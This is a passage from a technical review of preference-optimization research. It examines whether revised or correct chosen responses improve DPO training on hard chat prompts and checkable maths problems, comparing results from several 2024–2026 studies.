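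Three papers from 2026 propose further remedies. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* attributes displacement to the lack of normalisation in the implicit reward and adds a penalty that acts mostly on very unlikely words. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* changes the measure of distance from the reference model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* treats ambiguous pairs as comparisons that give some local information, instead of directly optimising a margin on them. Pang and colleagues tested two older fixes on UltraFeedback that add a term to the DPO loss to keep the chosen answer likely. Neither did as well as their own method, which uses pairs with small score gaps for imitation.

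### Revision in other experiments

Plain DPO has worked well with revised answers in other work. In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 edit the rejected answer in each UltraFeedback pair, with the original chosen answer as a guide, and used the result as the new chosen response. Length-controlled win rate rose from 16.0 to 20.6 for a Llama 3 8B model and from 15.1 to 18.6 for Mistral 7B. Much of this gain comes from shorter answers. The Llama model's answers became a quarter shorter, while its raw win rate stayed about the same (14.8 before, 14.4 after).

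Other models had written both answers in those pairs. In their tests on question answering and maths, however, Jiang and colleagues used the trained model's own output as the rejected response and compared a revision of it with the dataset's reference answer. Revision raised average accuracy from 61.3% to 63.4% on question answering and from 48.3% to 49.1% on maths. These gains are small, but they come from plain DPO and from tests with definite answers.

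When Jiang and colleagues sorted the original UltraFeedback pairs into six groups by edit distance, training on the middle groups produced the best models. LC was 7.7 for the most similar pairs, 10.5 for the third group and 7.9 for the least similar. The average gradient was about four times as large for the least similar pairs as for the most similar, which fits the idea that the push toward the chosen response and the push away from the rejected one partly cancel when the two share most of their words.

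Wang and colleagues tried the opposite compromise, having the weaker model help write the better answers. In one version, Gemma rewrote the 72B model's answer in its own words. In the other, the 72B model supplied only the first few tokens, four by default, and Gemma wrote the rest. They produced the chosen and rejected answers in each pair the same way.

| Source of both answers | Average reward | Consistency with Gemma | LC | Arena-Hard |
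|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| 72B model | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Gemma rewriting the 72B model's answer | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 | 56.9 |
| Gemma continuing the 72B model's opening | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

Consistency measures how natural the wording is for Gemma, and is near 1 for text Gemma would readily write itself. Rewriting kept the higher reward but brought no gain over Gemma's ordinary answers, whereas continuing an opening did bring a gain. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the model's own answer declines to describe a specific event, but the opening "A few years ago" leads it to describe one in detail. The comparison is somewhat biased towards continuation, because Wang and colleagues tuned its learning rate and the length of the opening, while the ordinary on-policy runs used settings recommended in earlier work.

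### Revision for difficult instructions

Cheng and colleagues come closest to revising answers to hard prompts. They study instructions with several requirements at once and train only on attempts that fail. Their method, also called SPaR, uses two copies of a model:

1. The first copy, the actor, writes several answers to an instruction.
2. The second copy, the refiner, judges each answer several times and takes a majority vote on whether it meets every requirement.
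3. The refiner revises a failed answer in several ways, judges the results and revises those in turn, until it accepts one. This is the tree search.
4. The actor trains with plain DPO, with the accepted revision as the chosen response and the failed answer as the rejected one.
5. The refiner trains on its own successful judgments and revisions, and the cycle repeats.

Three cycles, each with 10,000 instructions, raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 77.9% to 81.8% on IFEval, which uses a program to check requirements such as a word count. On FollowBench, which also covers requirements of style and content, the score rose from 63.5% to 68.8%. Some of the FollowBench gain came from initial fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, which had already raised the score to 66.8%.

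Revision seems to account for a good part of the improvement. Without the revised pairs, the share of IFEval prompts with every requirement met was 2.6 points lower, and the FollowBench score was 3.1 points lower. Revising without the tree search lowered the scores by 2.0 and 1.7 points. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so differences of this size could partly be chance, though scores fell on both tests. Two methods that train on pairs of independently sampled answers also scored lower on both tests.

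Some of the accepted revisions were still wrong. On a separate set of 200 failed answers, the final refiner judged 90.5% of its own revisions successful, but GPT-4o accepted only 79.0%.

Revising the instruction can sometimes be an alternative to improving the answer. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) considers a pair in which one answer meets requirements A to D and the other meets D to F. If the first is the chosen response, the model may learn that E and F are undesirable. The paper proposes reversing the requirements that the chosen answer fails, for example by changing "include a title" to "do not include a title". The answer then satisfies the whole instruction, so there is no need to find a better one.

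### What this means for the 70B answers

These experiments make the poor result with 70B answers less surprising. Xiao, Kim and colleagues paired a stronger model's answers with rejected answers from Tulu, the same arrangement that hurt Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This pairing could have done harm even if the 70B answers were excellent.

The contrast between sources may not explain the whole loss, though. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiment, replacing every chosen answer left LC 7.9 points below DPO on judged on-policy pairs. If the harm is proportional to the share of prompts, replacing 40% would lower LC by about 3.1 points, whereas Tulu lost 8.3. This estimate is rough because the models, the value of $\beta$ and the length of training all differ. Tulu's answers also became much longer, which did not happen to the same extent with GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

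Revising Tulu's answers would probably have avoided much of the harm, but it might not have raised the score. With plain DPO, revisions gave a lower LC than judged on-policy pairs, which are close to what Tulu already had. The evidence that revision improves on such pairs comes from experiments that used a different objective, started with off-policy pairs, or used instructions with explicit requirements.

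None of these experiments revised answers only on prompts with a low mean reward. Many of the failures that Cheng and colleagues corrected were oversights, such as a missing closing sentence, which a light edit can fix. If an answer to a hard prompt takes the wrong approach from its first line, revising it means replacing most of it.

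## Hard reasoning problems whose answers can be checked

In open-ended chat, a reward model can give a new chosen response a higher score than the old one even when the new one is no better. On a maths problem with a known answer, a program can check whether a response's final answer is correct, which removes most of the doubt about whether the new response is an improvement.

But a hard problem may then yield no preference pair. A reward model will rank five wrong answers, but a checker gives them all the same score, so none can be the chosen response and the usual recipe skips the problem. Finding a correct solution turns a skipped problem into a pair with one right and one wrong answer. That is a much bigger change than replacing a mediocre chat answer with a slightly better one.

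### The odds of finding a correct solution

If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that $n$ samples include at least one correct solution is $1 - 0.95^n$.

| Samples | Chance of at least one correct solution |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 59 | 95% |

Out of a thousand such problems, about 230 would produce a pair with five samples each, and about 640 would with twenty. The extra sampling nearly triples the number of usable problems here, while in chat the same increase raises the chosen answer's reward by only about 0.7 standard deviations.

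A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, especially in multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model solves a four-option question 5% of the time and otherwise guesses. It will pick the right option in about 29% of its attempts, but only about one in six of those will come from sound reasoning. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by having the model write its reasoning as a formal program that a logic solver can run. It accepts a solution as the chosen response only if the answer is right and the program gives it real support. Right answers with weak support can serve as rejected responses.

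### Ways to get a correct chosen response

Drawing more samples gives chosen responses that best match the model's own distribution, because the model generated them. But the number of samples needed rises quickly as problems get harder. Finding one correct solution takes 20 samples on average at a 5% success rate and 1,000 at 0.1%.

A hint can make a model more likely to solve a problem while still letting it write the solution itself. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method that gives hints only when every unaided attempt has failed. Training reweights the hinted solutions because the model would have been less likely to write them without the hint. *G-Zero* (2026) applies a similar idea to DPO on open-ended tasks, with the hinted answer as the chosen response and the unaided one as the rejected response. It filters out pairs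 in which the hint moved the answer too far from what the model would normally write.

Revising a failed solution can preserve even more of the original. If the chosen and rejected solutions share their opening steps $a$ and then continue with $b_w$ and $b_l$, the opening cancels exactly in the DPO gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\,b_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\,b_l \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b_w \mid x, a) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b_l \mid x, a).$$

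When both solutions in a pair begin with the same steps, DPO trains only on what follows them. If the solutions are written separately, DPO may make nine correct steps less likely because the tenth was wrong. *MDPO* (2025) attributes DPO's small gains on long maths problems to this, and adds pairs in which a corrected calculation is preferred to the faulty one.

*Med-REFL* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) leaves the mistake in the chosen response. In its main pairs, which come from medical exam questions, both answers make an error and then try to fix it, but only the chosen one succeeds. DPO on these pairs and some ordinary reasoning pairs raised the average accuracy of Huatuo-o1-8B, a medical reasoning model, from 50.8% to 54.4% over seven benchmarks. The paper does not separate the questions by difficulty.

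When the model being trained never solves a problem, the chosen response can still come from a reference solution or a stronger model. These responses match the model's distribution least well, and pairing them with its own failures creates the same contrast in style that did harm in chat, even when a checker has verified the answers.

### Adding human solutions to the pairs

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, 2024) were among the first to get large gains on reasoning from a form of DPO. They sampled 30 solutions from Llama-2-70B-Chat for each of about 7,500 grade-school problems in GSM8K. They paired right solutions with wrong ones, up to ten pairs per problem, trained the model on these pairs, and repeated the process with the new model.

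Some problems had no correct sample, so the researchers added the dataset's human-written solution to the pool of possible chosen responses. This matters most for hard problems. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, 30 samples contain no correct solution 21% of the time, and the human solution is then the chosen response in every pair. If the model solves it 60% of the time, the human solution is one of about 19 candidates. No human-written reasoning was available for ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, so the researchers left out questions without a correct sample.

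They also changed the loss, adding a term that directly rewards the model for making the chosen response likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}.$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen response, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. The experiments used $\alpha = 1$. The next table shows accuracy after one round of training. MATH is a set of competition problems.

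| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Imitation of the chosen responses | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Plain DPO did not work well even when the chosen responses were correct. On both maths tests it did worse than imitating the same responses, and on MATH it brought no gain. On GSM8K, plain DPO made the chosen solutions less likely during training, while DPO with the added term made them more likely. The drop is likelihood displacement again, and here the lost probability can go to wrong solutions.

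Further rounds raised accuracy to 81.6% on GSM8K, 86.7% on ARC and 20.8% on MATH. Pairs can also run out on easy questions. On ARC, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third, because the model no longer gave any wrong answers to many questions.

These experiments don't show how much the human solutions contributed. Pang, Yuan and colleagues report no GSM8K run without those solutions and don't break down the gains by how often the model originally solved each problem.

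### Refining low-scoring solutions

Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (CU-DPO), include revised solutions in DPO training on harder maths. They took 150 problems from each of three datasets and sampled eight solutions per problem, prompting for a different strategy each time, such as working backwards. A seven-billion-parameter language model then scored each solution from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence.

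About a third of the 3,600 solutions scored below 0.4. DeepSeek-R1 8B, which wrote all the solutions, tried to repair these in up to five rounds, keeping the same strategy. It was told that the solution contained errors or was incomplete, but was not given the score or the correct answer. Mohsin and colleagues kept a revision only if it scored higher than the original. They report that 87.8% of the attempts reached at least 0.6, after 2.3 rounds on average.

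The scores for these revisions come from a judge model rather than a comparison with the known answer, so the revisions are not strictly verified. The judge's scores correlated with measured solution quality at 0.85, which makes them informative but fallible. Its scores for the same solution also varied by about 0.09 between runs, so a revision could beat the original by luck. This variation is too small to explain most of the reported improvements, but a revision could still score higher just because it looks more careful.

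Training had two phases. The first used only original solutions, in 3,150 pairs that compared the best strategy for each problem with the other seven. The second introduced the revised solutions, in 2,680 pairs meant to improve how well the model carries out a strategy.

| DeepSeek-R1 8B, accuracy (%) | DeepMath | HARDMath2 | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.2 | 42.1 | 38.5 |
| DPO with binary labels | 65.3 | 43.2 | 39.4 |
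| CU-DPO, first phase only | 66.1 | 43.7 | 37.8 |
| CU-DPO, both phases | 69.8 | 48.7 | 44.2 |

The second phase accounts for most of the improvement, but the revisions may not be responsible, since only 691 of its pairs (25.8%) included a revised solution. The rest compared two original solutions. Each problem had only one original solution per strategy, so those pairs must have compared different strategies, contrary to the phase's stated purpose.

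The share of pairs with a revised solution was 11% for ProofNet, 23% for DeepMath and 43% for HARDMath2. If the revisions drove the gains, HARDMath2 should have gained the most from the second phase. But the average gains across the seven models tested were nearly identical, at 5.4 points for ProofNet and DeepMath and 5.6 for HARDMath2. This comparison gives no sign that revision was the main cause of the gains, though it is a weak check because training on one dataset probably helps on the others too. The ablations test the first phase alone and performance with the best strategy supplied, and neither removes the revisions from the second phase.

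The size of the gains is also uncertain. With 150 test problems per dataset, a score near 64% has a standard error of about four percentage points. The evaluation must also have differed in some way from the paper's description. The paper describes the baseline as one deterministic run on 150 problems, but such a run cannot score 64.2%, because 96 correct answers make 64.0% and 97 make 64.7%.

On U-MATH, the hardest of the other tests, accuracy fell for four of the seven models, but by at most 0.4 points, which may be noise. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that local repairs help less when a problem needs a new idea. This is plausible, and it would make revision less useful on the problems where sampling fails.

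### Adding correct solutions to unsolved problems

The most direct test comes from outside DPO. *LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) collected the training problems that a model did not solve in any of 32 attempts. These made up 46.6% of a maths dataset for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 25.8% for one with eight billion. The models probably failed some of these by chance, since a problem that a model solves 5% of the time has a 19% chance of 32 straight failures.

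Their method repairs a failed solution as follows:

1. Take the first 80% of the failed solution and represent its words as vectors, as the model does internally.
2. Adjust these vectors in up to ten small steps, so that the correct final answer becomes more likely and the original failed ending less likely. A constraint keeps them within the range spanned by real words.
3. Have the model write a new ending from the adjusted opening, and discard the result if the final answer is wrong.
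4. Turn the adjusted vectors back into words and use the complete solution for training.

The table gives average accuracy on four maths tests after training on only the unsolved problems. The reinforcement learning method is GRPO, which gets no training signal from a problem when all attempts fail.

| Training | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 18.2 |
| GRPO, 8 samples | 14.7 | 19.4 |
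| GRPO, 16 samples | 17.7 | 21.0 |
| Imitation of the repaired solutions | 17.6 | 21.3 |
| GRPO, 8 samples plus repaired solutions | 18.1 | 22.6 |

Adding the repaired solutions to GRPO raised accuracy by more than three points for both models and did slightly better than doubling the number of samples. Two of the four tests have only 30 problems each, so the small lead over extra sampling is uncertain.

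The advantage remained when the 8B model trained on the whole dataset. It scored 32.8 with ordinary GRPO, 34.3 with twice as many samples and 35.8 with repaired solutions. Ordinary GRPO effectively drops a problem when all attempts fail, so the comparison shows that supplying a correct solution can work better than dropping the problem. By contrast, Xiao, Kim and colleagues found that dropping hard chat prompts worked better than improving their chosen answers.

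A few correct solutions may be enough to start learning on hard problems if those problems share skills. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) tests this in a simulation where each hard problem requires four difficult decisions, and the same kinds of decision recur across problems. Training accepted an average of only 7.4 correct solutions written with outside guidance, but learning still started. The simulation was built to have this overlap, so it shows how the effect can arise but not how often it does.

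### What DPO studies show about unsolved problems

*Socratic-Zero* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses plain DPO. The model attempts each problem eight times, and if every attempt fails, a reference solution becomes the chosen response. On a problem with a 5% success rate, all eight attempts would fail about two times in three. A much larger model writes the solutions to most of the problems and invents new problems based on the smaller model's mistakes.

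Training an 8B model this way raised its average score on seven maths tests from 35.9% to 56.1%. But the training combined new problems, repeated training and reference solutions, and no ablation removes the reference solutions, so their separate effect is unclear. One ablation suggests that the reference solutions are not enough by themselves. Without an initial round of supervised fine-tuning, the same procedure raised accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 9.6% to 12.0%, compared with 28.0% when fine-tuning came first.

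Ganguly and colleagues come closest to reporting DPO gains by difficulty. They gave their four-billion-parameter model four attempts at each of 7,254 test problems before and after training. Before training, the model solved 2,379 of the problems in some attempts but not all. The fully trained model solved 86.7% of these in all four attempts, so most of the gain came from making the model reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

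DPO contributed little on the hardest problems. The original model failed all four attempts on roughly 220 problems, about 3% of the total. Supervised fine-tuning cut this number to 33, and DPO then cut it to 16. Fine-tuning had left little for DPO to gain. Some of these successes may also be lucky, since many of the tasks are multiple-choice. Still, the model seems to have learned to solve problems it had previously failed mostly by imitating correct solutions, before DPO trained it to prefer them to wrong ones.

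None of these studies isolates the effect of correct chosen responses in DPO, although others may. Isolating it would require training on a fixed set of unsolved problems with and without correct chosen responses, with all other data unchanged. A further run could add the same number of correct solutions to easier problems, to check whether any gain comes just from more data.

### Why the results look better than in chat

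The evidence from checkable problems supports using better chosen responses more than the chat results do. Correct solutions made unsolved problems useful for reinforcement learning and imitation, and the DPO results are consistent with a similar benefit. But the best evidence comes from other training methods, and plain DPO did poorly on maths even when the chosen responses were correct.

The first difference is that the chosen response can improve more on unsolved maths problems than on hard chat prompts. In maths, a correct solution replaces a wrong one, and a checker confirms it. A new answer to a hard chat prompt may be only a little better, and some prompts, such as the question about the needle in the monkey's ear, have no good answer.

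Learning also carries over more easily between maths problems, because a method that solves one often solves others. The maths tests require the same kind of skill as the training problems, whereas AlpacaEval 2 covers many kinds of request.

The source of the chosen response probably matters in both settings. Guo and colleagues built their chosen responses from the model's own failed attempts, so their success doesn't show that any correct solution would work just as well.
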